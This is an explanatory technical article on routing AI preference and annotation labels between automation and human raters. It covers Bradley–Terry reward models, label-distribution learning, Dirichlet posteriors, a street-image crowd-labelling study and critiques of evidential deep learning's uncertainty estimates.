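# Deciding which AI preference labels need human raters and which can be automated

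## Preference labels, disagreement and label distributions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their responses. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone, clarity or the right amount of detail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. They use these labels to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. Third, they train the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

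Collecting human preference labels can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to Lambert, who notes that many teams new to the method use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. For some pairs of responses, an AI system and nearly all people would choose the same one, so paying people to label them adds little information. For other pairs, people disagree, so no single label can represent their views, whether it comes from a person or an AI. A developer who could tell these cases apart in advance could automate the clear pairs and send the rest to people. This requires a way to represent disagreement, but the usual method of training reward models keeps very little information about it.

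### How preference labels train a reward model

The recipe is older than today's chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip they preferred. A comparison took the contractors three to five seconds, and in some domains people found comparing clips easier than scoring them. To turn the choices into scores, the researchers used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry had published in 1952. Most reward models for language use the same one. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

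P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each response an even chance. A lead of 1 gives the leader a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score has no meaning on its own. In the words of OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the score difference is the "log odds" that a human labeler will prefer one response to the other.

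Training runs the formula backwards. The reward model scores both responses, the formula converts the gap into a probability for the response that the rater chose, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model gave the chosen response a 50% chance of being preferred, its loss on that pair is 0.69. At 95% the loss is 0.05, and at 5% it is 3.0. An optimiser adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. This is logistic regression applied to score differences.

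The formula gives each response a single score, which all raters share. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that this treats a response's worth to a rater as its score plus random noise, with the same variance for every response. Under this assumption, raters differ because of chance and not because they want different things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, advises reading the formula as a local approximation, since real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, rater expertise and disagreement about values.

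### What majority voting discards

When raters disagree about a pair of responses, developers commonly take a majority vote, which leaves one hard label per pair. Suppose ten raters split 6 to 4 on one pair and another ten all agree on a second pair. After the vote, the two pairs have identical labels. For both pairs, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, so training pushes toward the same large gap.

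The alternative is to keep the shares. If a fraction p of raters chose A, and d is A's lead in score, the loss becomes

loss = −[p ln σ(d) + (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))],

and it is lowest where d = ln(p / (1 − p)). For the 6-to-4 pair the best lead is 0.41. A 9-to-1 pair would call for 2.2. The same result follows if a developer skips the vote and feeds in each rater's choice as a separate training example, because the individual losses add up to this formula. So the Bradley–Terry model can absorb shares perfectly well, and the loss of information happens earlier, when somebody counts the votes and keeps only the winner. Christiano and colleagues had already written their loss for shares: they stored each judgment as a distribution over the two clips, with half on each for a tie.

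Majority voting is reasonable when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes. The vote removes the mistakes, and a developer can improve on it by giving more weight to raters with a good record. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which draws on social choice theory, describes such weighted votes as standard practice. It argues for keeping the whole distribution mainly on subjective questions, where disagreement can be legitimate. Keeping more detail doesn't always help. Raters often say how strongly they prefer a response, and developers usually reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected". According to Lambert, Meta used the strength of preference in training its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank with scale.

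The choice of label also determines what counts as success. Developers usually grade a reward model by accuracy, meaning how often it picks the majority's favourite. For the 6-to-4 pair, a model that gives the favourite a 51% chance and a model that gives it 99% both count as correct. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims to reproduce the observed shares instead of treating them as a noisy version of one true preference, and scores models by squared error. On that measure the first model's error is 0.008 and the second's is 0.15. This second kind of score matters when a model's confidence is used to decide which pairs need a human, because accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that gives close calls near-even odds from one that is overconfident.

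Even when the training data include the share of raters who preferred each response, a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together. Suppose raters choose at random between two nearly identical summaries, while half of them love one joke and half love another. Both pairs split 50–50, so both get a score gap of zero. This is Fang and colleagues' main criticism of the model, and several groups have built reward models that give each response more than one number to get around it.

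### Label-distribution learning

Machine-learning researchers call the general method of training on shares label-distribution learning (LDL). *Label Distribution Learning* (Geng, 2014) addresses objects that no single label describes well. A photographed face, for example, may show mostly surprise, some fear and a trace of happiness. An LDL model predicts how much each label contributes to the description of the face, rather than picking one label as an ordinary classifier does.

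The input is an item x, such as an image or a pair of responses. The target is a list of numbers d(y), one for every possible label y, each between 0 and 1 and together adding up to 1. The model outputs a list p(y) of the same form, and training makes the two lists as similar as possible. Geng considers several measures of similarity and sets out the method with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

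KL = Σ d(y) ln( d(y) / p(y) ), summed over all labels y.

The divergence is zero when prediction and target match and grows as they move apart. For a target of 60–40, the divergence is 0.016 if the prediction is 51–49 and 1.18 if it is 99–1.

Ordinary classification is the special case in which one label has d = 1 and all others have 0. The sum then reduces to −ln p(correct label), the standard loss for training classifiers. A classifier with c labels has c possible answers, and its probabilities matter only for determining which label is most likely. An LDL model can give infinitely many answers because its output is the whole distribution. Every value therefore matters, and the natural test is the distance between the predicted and actual distributions. With just two labels, "A is better" and "B is better", and with p(A) = σ(d), Geng's loss equals the share-based Bradley–Terry loss apart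 from a constant that training cannot affect. Training a reward model on vote shares is therefore LDL with two labels.

Geng calls d(y) a "description degree", the portion of a full description that the label supplies, and stresses that it is not the probability that the label is correct. It doesn't have to be a share of votes either, since some of the paper's datasets have no raters and record how active yeast genes were at successive times. For preference labels, it is more useful to read d(y) narrowly, as the share of people who would give answer y. That share still leaves out who gave which answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Label Distribution with Dirichlet Process Mixture Model*, criticise most label distribution learning methods for assuming a single pattern of labelling behind the data when annotators follow several.

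Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, tested whether the extra information in a label distribution helps a model. They recruited 480 people to judge images of handwritten digits and of synthetic digits that a network had made by blending two numerals. About six people saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained small networks on either the distribution of answers or the majority label from those same answers, so the most common label was the same in both conditions. Earlier comparisons had mixed the benefit of using distributions with the benefit of correcting mistakes in older labels.

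On handwritten images where people had disagreed, the strongest of the three networks matched the human majority 76.6% of the time after training on label distributions and 73.7% after training on majority labels. The difference in KL divergence was much larger, with 0.67 after training on distributions and 1.66 after training on majority labels. On images where people had been unanimous, the two kinds of training gave almost the same divergence. Training on distributions also made the network's confidence follow human doubt more closely. The correlation between its confidence and the share of raters who had answered "unsure" was −0.70, compared with −0.47 after training on majority labels. Routing, which means deciding for each item whether to accept an automated label or ask a person, depends on this kind of signal. However, the evidence comes from digits and small networks, and Pavlovic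 and colleagues warn against applying it to language tasks without further tests.

### A few answers as a sample of a population

Geng's method takes the target distribution as given. In practice, a developer has only a handful of answers per item, and the share among five raters can differ greatly from the share among everyone who might have answered. *Learning to Predict Population-Level Label Distributions* (Liu, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2019) addresses this gap with population-level LDL, which treats the collected labels as a small sample and aims to predict the distribution of answers across the whole population.

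Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021), in *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, cite earlier findings that three to ten annotators are enough to identify the majority answer, which can then serve as a hard label, but add that such numbers are far too small to measure the spread of opinion. Small panels also identify the majority reliably only when that majority is large. A panel of five random people returns a majority of "no" less than 1% of the time if 90% of the population would say yes, but 32% of the time if 60% would.

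Liu and colleagues address small samples by grouping items whose raters answered in similar proportions and treating all the answers in a group as one larger sample. Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Pooling for Population-Level Label Distribution Learning*, instead give each item its own group, made up of all items within a chosen KL divergence of it. Both methods measure similarity using the same small samples they are meant to improve. If 70% of people would endorse an item, five out of five raters will still say yes about 17% of the time, and the item will then be pooled with items that nearly everyone endorses.

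The 2020 paper also reverses Geng's order for the KL divergence, putting the prediction first and the observed shares second. In a small sample where all five raters say yes, the observed share of "no" is zero, so the reversed divergence is infinite for any model that gives "no" a nonzero probability. Geng's order avoids this problem, but it still treats five out of five as a true share of 100%.

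### Counting answers with the Dirichlet distribution

A better description of five unanimous answers would give a range of possible population shares and how plausible each one is. The Dirichlet distribution does this. It is a probability distribution over label distributions: for K possible answers, it assigns a density to every way in which the population might divide among them. Its parameters are K positive numbers α₁, …, α_K, and the density at shares x₁, …, x_K is proportional to

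x₁^(α₁ − 1) × x₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × x_K^(α_K − 1).

The expected share of answer i is m = αᵢ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the parameters. The variance of that share is m(1 − m)/(α₀ + 1), so a larger α₀ means less uncertainty.

A developer updates the Dirichlet distribution by adding the number of answers of each kind, nᵢ, to the prior counts αᵢ, which represent what they believe before anyone answers. The result, called the posterior, is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αᵢ + nᵢ. This works because the probability of the observed answers is x₁^n₁ × … × x_K^n_K, and multiplying it by the density above adds the exponents. Suppose raters may choose "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", the prior counts are 1, 1 and 1, and ten raters answer 6, 3 and 1. The posterior parameters are 7, 4 and 2, and the expected shares are 54%, 31% and 15%.

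With two possible answers, the Dirichlet distribution is called the Beta distribution. Prior counts of 1 and 1 give the uniform prior, under which every population share from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After five yes answers out of five, the posterior is Beta(6, 1), and the chance that more than 90% of the population would say yes is 1 − 0.9⁶, about 0.47. After twenty out of twenty, the posterior is Beta(21, 1), and the chance is 1 − 0.9²¹, about 0.89. The observed share is 100% in both cases, so a model trained on shares alone would receive the same target for both.

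| Yes answers | Posterior | Expected share of yes | Standard deviation | Chance that over 90% would say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Beta(6, 1) | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 20 of 20 | Beta(21, 1) | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 3 of 5 | Beta(4, 3) | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 60 of 100 | Beta(61, 41) | 0.60 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |

These figures depend on the prior, especially when there are few answers. If the developer starts with half a count for each possible answer, another common choice, the chance for five out of five rises from 0.47 to 0.71, while the chance for twenty out of twenty rises only from 0.89 to 0.96.

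Under the uniform prior, it takes 15 unanimous answers to bring the chance above 0.8 and 28 to bring it above 0.95. Few developers would pay for that many answers on every pair. To use fewer, they have to know something about the item before anyone answers, for instance from a network that predicts the posterior from the item.

The update rule also assumes that raters answer independently and are a random sample of the population of interest. Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan caution that the annotator pool may not represent that population. For example, if all twenty raters are contractors from one country, their agreement can make a developer very sure only of how contractors from that country would answer.

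### Three reasons to doubt a label

When an automated system picks response A over response B with 60% confidence, people may be split, with about 60 in 100 choosing A. The system may instead have learned from so few answers about such pairs that 60% is a rough guess, and the true share could be much higher or lower. Or the system may be wrong, and nearly everyone would choose B. The confidence figure is the same in all three cases, but the value of another human answer differs.

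Collecting more answers reduces the uncertainty that comes from having too few. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) separates uncertainty in the label, given by the probability of each answer, from "second-order" uncertainty about those probabilities. Each new answer adds to the total count in the Dirichlet posterior and, on average, narrows the posterior. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) uses this kind of Bayesian inference to separate an item's ambiguity from the effect of a small sample.

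A human split is an item on which people would still disagree however many were asked. More answers measure the split more precisely but do not remove it. In the last two rows of the table, the standard deviation falls from 0.17 to 0.05 as the number of answers rises from 5 to 100, while the expected share stays near 0.6. That precision can be worth paying for once, but further votes on the same pair do not settle how the reward model should handle people who want different things.

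Some apparent splits come from careless or tired raters. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison. Under that assumption, a population that agrees completely would appear split 95–5 in the data. Clearer instructions or more careful raters would reduce this apparent disagreement, but more answers of the same quality would not. *Subjective Logic Encodings* treats raters' reliability and confidence as properties of the measurement, and notes that reliable, confident raters may still disagree.

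Machine error means that people mostly agree and the automated label differs from theirs. In a study by Pavlovic and colleagues, for example, an existing model labeled synthetic images of blended digits, and the human majority chose a different digit on about a third of them. Even on easy images, where people were unanimous, the strongest network agreed with them 78% of the time after training on the model's labels, compared with 92.5% after training on the human majority labels.

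If 95% of people would choose B and the system chose A, one randomly chosen rater will expose the mistake 19 times out of 20. The rater's answer corrects only that label, so the system will repeat the mistake on similar pairs until somebody retrains it on the corrections. When people split 60–40 on a pair and the system picks the majority's choice, a rater will still contradict it 40% of the time. A developer who counts every contradiction as a machine error will therefore change many labels that matched the majority, mostly on the pairs where people are divided.

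## Street images: predicting a crowd's answers and automating the clear ones

A developer who cannot pay for twenty answers on every item can train a network to predict the posterior that twenty answers would produce. Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*, did this for photographs of streets. Companies that build driver-assistance systems buy large numbers of bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark pedestrians or signs in an image. To save money, they usually have only one person draw each box. This leaves mistakes, so other people check the boxes by answering simple questions about them. The network predicts how a crowd would answer such a question. If the prediction is confident enough, the system accepts it as the label. Otherwise, it asks people.

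### Twenty answers about one box

The researchers took 5,077 daylight scenes from EuroCity Persons, a public dataset of European street images, and had a labelling company mark the people in them again, producing 32,711 boxes. For each box, 20 players on an online gaming platform earned in-game currency by answering whether they saw a human being. They could choose "no", "yes" or "can't solve", the last for boxes too dark, small or obstructed to judge.

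A second dataset contained 21,678 traffic signs from Mapillary, a collection of road images from around the world. Professional annotators gave five answers to each of six questions about each sign: whether something covers it, whether something covers most of it, whether it has a border, what shape it is, which side is visible and what condition it is in. Each dataset contains about 650,000 answers.

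Klugmann and colleagues treat "can't solve" as one more answer in the Dirichlet distribution. They start every task with a uniform prior and add the crowd's answers. Suppose 18 people answer yes, one answers no and one chooses "can't solve". In the order no, yes, can't solve, the posterior is Dirichlet(2, 19, 2). To reduce it to a single label distribution, they take the mode, the point where the density is highest:

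share of answer k at the mode = (αₖ − 1) / (sum of all parameters − K),

where K is the number of possible answers. Here the mode is 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, which are simply the crowd's vote shares. Under a uniform prior this always happens, because the formula subtracts exactly the counts that the prior added. The mode therefore does not reflect how many people answered.

Confidence depends only on the largest share at the mode:

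confidence = (K × largest share − 1) / (K − 1).

For the example, this gives (3 × 0.90 − 1) / 2 = 0.85. An even split among all possible answers scores 0, and a unanimous answer scores 1. If 60% say yes and 40% say no, confidence is 0.40.

### From an image to a posterior

The network receives a crop of the image and a mask that marks the object's position. It is a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, which had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. Its last layer produces one raw score per answer, and a formula turns these scores, z, into Dirichlet parameters:

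predicted parameters = A × s + n × t, with s = softmax(z) and t = softmax(Wz).

The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. W is a small matrix that the network learns, A is the total of the prior counts, and n is the number of answers the posterior should be based on, which the user supplies. Since s and t each add up to 1, the predicted parameters add up to A + n, as the parameters of a real posterior would. For the "human being" boxes, the total is 3 + 20 = 23.

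Training makes the predicted posterior overlap as much as possible with the one calculated from the crowd's answers. The researchers measure the overlap with the Bhattacharyya distance, because they consider the KL divergence unsuitable for Dirichlet distributions. For two densities f and g, it is

distance = −ln ∫ √(f(x) g(x)) dx.

Identical distributions have a distance of zero, and the distance grows as the overlap shrinks. For two Dirichlet distributions with parameters α and β, the integral has an exact solution:

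distance = ½ ln B(α) + ½ ln B(β) − ln B((α + β)/2),

where B(α) = Γ(α₁) × … × Γ(α_K) / Γ(α₁ + … + α_K). The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions, so that Γ(5) = 4! = 24. If the crowd's posterior is Dirichlet(2, 19, 2), a prediction of (3, 17, 3) has a distance of 0.15. A prediction of (9, 12, 2), which implies that barely half the crowd would say yes, has a distance of 1.76.

About 83% of the boxes have "yes" as their majority answer. To keep these boxes from dominating training, the researchers gave rare answers more weight in the loss. A unanimous "no" box counted about ten times as much as a unanimous "yes" box. They used 26,080 boxes for training, 3,158 for validation and 3,473 for testing, and kept all boxes from the same image in one set.

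For comparison, they trained two networks of almost identical design, one on hard labels and the other on the crowd's vote shares (soft labels). On the test boxes, the hard-label network matched the crowd's majority 89.3% of the time, the soft-label network 91.7% and the Dirichlet network 91.8%. The difference between the last two is three or four boxes. On a scale from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (opposite unanimous answers), the average distance between the predicted shares and the crowd's was 0.25 for the hard-label network, 0.14 for the soft-label network and 0.13 for the Dirichlet network. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from keeping the vote shares rather than from predicting a distribution over them.

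### Accepting the confident predictions

To decide which labels to automate, Klugmann and colleagues set a confidence threshold and accept every prediction above it. For each possible threshold, they calculate the share of items whose automated label they accept (coverage) and the accuracy of those labels. They plot accuracy against coverage and call the result the automation-correctness curve. When the threshold is high, they accept only a few labels and nearly all are correct, but lowering it adds mistakes along with more labels.

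The researchers use the validation images as the calibration set, the human-labelled items for choosing the threshold. They pick the lowest threshold at which accepted labels match the majority at least 99% of the time, then apply it to the test images, which played no part in the choice. To see how much the result depends on the particular validation images, they resample the validation set many times and repeat the procedure.

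The table shows the resulting 95% intervals for the Dirichlet network, next to the accuracy of all three networks on the full test sets.

| Question | Hard | Soft | Dirichlet | Coverage at the 99% target | Accuracy of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human being? | 89.3% | 91.7% | 91.8% | 69–79% | 97.8–99.4% |
| Sign occluded? | 90.6% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 56–69% | 97.3–99.0% |
| Heavily occluded? | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 87–94% | 98.8–99.7% |
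| Condition | 86.9% | 86.8% | 88.6% | 2–52% | 98.5–100% |
| Border? | 77.6% | 78.1% | 79.8% | 26–35% | 97.6–99.6% |
| Shape | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.1% | 76–87% | 98.6–99.7% |
| Visible side | 81.3% | 82.7% | 83.6% | 35–53% | 98.3–99.8% |

For the "human being" question, the system can label about three-quarters of the boxes without asking anyone. For sign condition, the same procedure might automate anywhere from almost none of the signs to half of them. The range is probably this wide because accuracy stays near 99% over many thresholds, so the choice of threshold depends on a handful of validation signs.

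The 99% figure is a target, not a guarantee. For the first occlusion question, it lies at the top of the interval. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes also favours thresholds that passed by luck, and methods with a statistical guarantee have to account for this.

Accuracy can also mislead when most boxes have the same answer. A program that always answered "yes" would match the majority on 83% of the test boxes, but it would miss every box without a person, and the check is meant to find those. At 74% coverage, a 1% error rate means about 26 mistakes. If the network made all of them by accepting "no" boxes as "yes", the check would miss 9% of the 294 "no" boxes. Klugmann and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may seem an odd target for unbalanced data, but defend it because they aim to remove the trivial cases.

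"Correct" here means that the label matches the crowd's majority. Because each sign got only five answers, some of the network's apparent mistakes on the border question may come from the small panel. The confidence score can be equally low when people disagree about a box and when the box is clear to people but the network can't read it. Sending both kinds to people is a sensible precaution in a safety check, but the score doesn't show whether one more answer would settle the label.

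The automation-correctness curves compare the Dirichlet network with the hard-label network, which it beats on all seven questions, but not with the soft-label network. On the sign questions, the Dirichlet network was 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the soft-label one, so it may have a small advantage in coverage too. Without a curve for the soft-label network, we can't tell how much of the automation depends on predicting posteriors and how much a simpler network would achieve.

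The savings are also still a projection. People labelled 29,238 of the 32,711 boxes (about 90%) for training and validation before the network automated any. The researchers intend the method for cases where the labelled part is small compared with what remains. If the same network automated 74% of another million similar boxes, 72% of all the boxes, including those used for training and validation, would need no human answers. With only another 29,238 boxes, the share would be 37%. Klugmann and one co-author work for Quality Match, an annotation company that has built many of these ideas into its platform, so an independent test on new images would be especially useful.

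### Reusing a prediction as a prior

Predictions below the threshold still contain information, so Klugmann and colleagues use them as priors and update them as people answer. This requires deciding how many human answers a prediction is worth. A predicted posterior with n = 20 would carry as much weight as 20 people's answers, although nobody has yet looked at the box.

The researchers therefore set n to 0, which leaves only the first part of the formula, A × s. They then blend the result with the uniform prior in a ratio of 2:1. For a question with three possible answers, this gives

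prior = ⅔ × (1, 1, 1) + ⅓ × 3s = (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) + s.

The numbers in s add up to 1, so the network's prediction counts as much as one human answer. Suppose s gives "yes" 90% and the other two answers 5% each. The prior is then about (0.72, 1.57, 0.72), and the expected share of "yes" is 52%. If the first person answers "no", that share falls to 39%. With a uniform prior, it would be 25% after the same answer.

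To test the learned prior, the researchers took the boxes that the system had not automated, drew answers one at a time from the 20 collected for each, and compared each updated estimate with the shares among all 20. After one answer, the estimates for nearly three-quarters of the boxes were within 0.6 of the crowd's shares with the learned prior, compared with about half with the uniform prior. The choice of prior mattered less as more answers arrived. The learned prior also helped on the sign questions, except for the first one about occlusion.

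The test shows that an image can replace part of the information in the first few answers, but not that a network needs to predict a posterior to do so. A soft-label network's predicted shares also add up to 1, and a developer could add them to (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) in the same way. They might even work better. Every training box had 20 answers, so the loss depended only on the sum 3s + 20t, and a network could shift part of its prediction from s to t and still produce the same posterior. Setting n to 0 removes t and leaves only s, which was never checked separately during training.

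### A width set by hand

Klugmann and colleagues present the posterior as an improvement on soft labels because it also expresses uncertainty about the shares. This is true of a posterior calculated from real answers, but when the posterior is predicted, the formula fixes the amount of uncertainty in advance.

The variance of an expected share depends only on the share itself and the parameter total. With n = 20, the total is 23 for every box, so any box with an expected "yes" share of 83% gets a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, whether it contains a pedestrian in plain view or an object unlike anything in the training images. If the user enters n = 5 for the same image, the standard deviation for that share rises to 12.6 points, and with n = 200 it falls to 2.7.

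Training cannot correct this. The predicted parameters and the target have the same total, so the terms that contain the totals cancel in the Bhattacharyya distance. What remains is

½ ln Γ(α₁) + ½ ln Γ(β₁) − ln Γ((α₁ + β₁)/2), plus the same expression for each of the other answers.

This compares how the two posteriors divide a fixed total among the answers. The network gets no reward for a wider posterior on an item that is difficult for it.

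Two boxes can look the same to the network even though all 20 people said yes to one and only 10 said yes to the other. If the network predicts 75% for both, its standard deviation will be about 9 points, and the actual share of yes answers for each box will be nearly three standard deviations away. A posterior that reflected this uncertainty would be much wider, or would have one peak near 100% and another near 50%.

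Vacuity, a common measure of how little evidence a network has about an item, has the same problem. *probly* (2026), a work on uncertainty-aware machine learning, defines it as the number of possible answers divided by the parameter total. It should be high for items unlike those the network was trained on, but in the street-image system it is 3/23, or 0.13, for every box.

The confidence formula uses only the mode, so the width would not affect which boxes go to people even if it varied. The decision to accept a prediction or ask people therefore depends on the predicted shares, which an ordinary soft-label network also supplies. The predicted posterior shows only what the usual calculation would give if 20 people answered as the network predicts. It does not include the chance that the network predicts the wrong answers.

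### Networks that learn the width

Other researchers have the network predict the parameter total. In evidential deep learning, the network assigns each answer a non-negative amount of "evidence", and that answer's Dirichlet parameter is the amount plus one. With no evidence, the distribution is uniform. Prior networks are trained to give narrow distributions for familiar items and flat ones for a separate set of unfamiliar items. Posterior networks estimate how dense the training data are near an item and convert that density into a count of answers.

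All three designs could in principle flag an object that the training images never included. The difficulty is to teach a network how wide its distribution should be, since the training data contain labels but no correct widths. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, set out a standard evidential loss. With y equal to 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, m the expected share and α₀ the parameter total, it is

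loss = Σ [(y − m)² + m(1 − m)/(α₀ + 1)] + λ × penalty.

The first term rewards accurate shares. The second falls as the total grows, so on its own it pushes the network toward unlimited certainty. The penalty, the KL divergence from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, pulls the total down. The developer chooses the penalty's strength, λ.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what several common losses of this family would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Starting from a uniform prior, the ideal output is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

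1 + (1/λ) × (true share of each answer).

With three answers and λ = 0.05, the parameters add up to 3 + 20 = 23 for every familiar item. This equals the total in the street-image system, but here the developer sets it through λ instead of n. (The squared-error loss above also has a fixed target, but no simple formula for it.) In experiments, the quantity meant to measure the networks' lack of knowledge stayed almost constant as the training set grew, although more data should have reduced it.

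Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the learned widths with a standard that does not depend on λ. They trained an ordinary network on each of 100 training sets drawn from the same artificial source and measured how much the networks' predictions varied, which shows how far a prediction depends on which data happened to be available. The widths from evidential networks clearly differed from this standard, especially where there were no training data. Without a penalty, one type of loss made the distributions almost infinitely narrow. Another type depended only on the expected shares, so Beta(2, 8) and Beta(20, 80) fitted equally well and repeated training runs gave different widths. Adding the penalty made training more stable, but in effect gave the network a fixed "uncertainty budget"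 to spread over the training items.

The problem may be that a single label provides too little information about a distribution over probabilities. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) had argued that such losses encourage a network to report more or less confidence than it should. Shen and colleagues found errors in its proofs but reached a similar conclusion in a different way. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) then extended the argument. An ordinary loss can reward honest probabilities because they predict the labels directly, but no loss seems to do the same for distributions over probabilities using only single labels.

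Defenders of the method make a more modest claim for it. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty away from the training data as intentional. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential learning as a heuristic, not an exact measure of uncertainty. The critics largely agree that it can be useful this way. Shen and colleagues regard evidential networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and Jürgens and colleagues note that detection only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. A developer could therefore send the items with the widest distributions to people, even if a total of 23 does not mean that the network's prediction is as informative as 20 real answers.

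A better-founded width can come from several networks. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki train a group of ordinary classifiers from different random starting points and fit a Dirichlet distribution to their predictions for each item. Rearranging the variance formula gives the parameter total:

α₀ = m(1 − m)/v − 1,

where m is the average predicted share and v is its variance across the networks. If the networks put "yes" at 80% on average with a standard deviation of 5 points, the total is 63. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the total is only 3. They report that ranking items by the resulting variance was more useful for deciding which predictions to withhold than the evidential networks they tested. Shen and colleagues also got better results by training networks on different subsets of the data and then teaching a single network to reproduce their spread. Both methods cost more because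 they require several networks.

Klugmann and colleagues had already done most of that work. They trained each model five times to reduce random variation, but combined the five predictions into one central value. They could have used the disagreement among the five to set a different width for each box.

Another solution uses the crowd's repeated answers. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that a model can separate uncertainty due to what it hasn't learned from real variation in the labels, if it is trained or later adjusted on several independent labels per item. The 20 answers per box meet this requirement. The method needs rapidly more data as it considers more labels together. With three possible answers, two labels can form 9 ordered combinations, five can form 243, and 20 can form about 3.5 billion. But small groups of labels are enough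 for a useful separation.

Most of the evidence on learned widths comes from images with one accepted label each. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors*, studied a task on which people often disagree, naming the emotion in recorded speech. Three annotators judged each of 10,039 utterances and could choose more than one emotion. All three agreed on only 24% of the utterances, and 25% had no single majority label. Emotion researchers usually discard utterances without one.

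Wu and colleagues trained a prior network on each annotator's labels separately. In their model, the width describes how annotators differ from one another. If one annotator hears anger, another sadness and a third frustration, the average is the same as if all three had heard a mixture of the three emotions. A soft-label network would have the same target in both cases, but the prior network can distinguish confident annotators who disagree from annotators who are each unsure.

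The researchers then tested how well four systems separated utterances with a majority label from those without one. They scored the systems by average precision, on which guessing would give about 0.75. The hard-label system scored 0.795, the soft-label system 0.834 and the prior network 0.832. A system trained with both the soft-label and prior-network losses scored 0.856. The researchers based these scores on the entropy of the expected shares, which measures how evenly the shares are spread and does not reflect the width of the Dirichlet distribution. The experiment supports combining the two kinds of training, but does not show whether the learned width helps to find contested items.

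A Dirichlet distribution may also have the wrong shape, even if a network sets its width well. Zhang, Tsuchida and Sejdinovic (2024), in *Label Distribution Learning using the Squared Neural Family on the Probability Simplex*, point out that most label-distribution learning methods predict a single distribution without indicating how reliable it is. Their model learns a more flexible distribution over label distributions. This distribution can have several peaks, so it could represent the two look-alike boxes, one unanimous and one evenly divided. In their tests, the model's intervals adapted to individual items better than those of a plain Dirichlet model.

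### Measuring ambiguity with few answers

Apart from automating labels, the street-image system can find boxes that people will probably disagree about. Klugmann and colleagues summarise each label distribution with an ambiguity score between 0 and 1. For the "human being" question, the score is

ambiguity = 1 − η × |2p − 1|,

where p is the share of "yes" among people who answered yes or no. The factor η is 1 if nobody chooses "can't solve" and falls to 0.4 if 20% do. With 19 yes answers and one no, the ambiguity is 0.10. If one of the yes answers becomes "can't solve", it rises to 0.29.

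On the test boxes, the Dirichlet network's predicted ambiguity rose steadily with the crowd's actual ambiguity but was generally too high, perhaps partly because training gave extra weight to rare answers. The hard-label network captured the crowd's ambiguity only weakly. A developer could therefore use the Dirichlet network's scores to sort boxes from clear to contested, but not to measure exactly how much the crowd disagrees.

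The strong effect of a single "can't solve" answer reflects a choice by the researchers and has no simple interpretation. Klugmann and Kondermann, both of Quality Match, replaced the score in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*. They define ambiguity as the probability that one annotator cannot solve the task or, if they can, that a second annotator who can also solve it gives a different answer. If q is the share of "can't solve" and p₁, …, p_C are the shares among the remaining answers, then

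ambiguity = q + (1 − q) × (1 − p₁² − … − p_C²).

Eighteen yes answers, one no and one "can't solve" give a score of 0.14. An even division between yes and no scores 0.50, because two randomly chosen people would disagree half the time. Only a task that everyone finds unsolvable scores 1. The paper also offers a rescaled version in which an even division scores 1, but that score rises quickly, and an 80–20 division already reaches 0.64.

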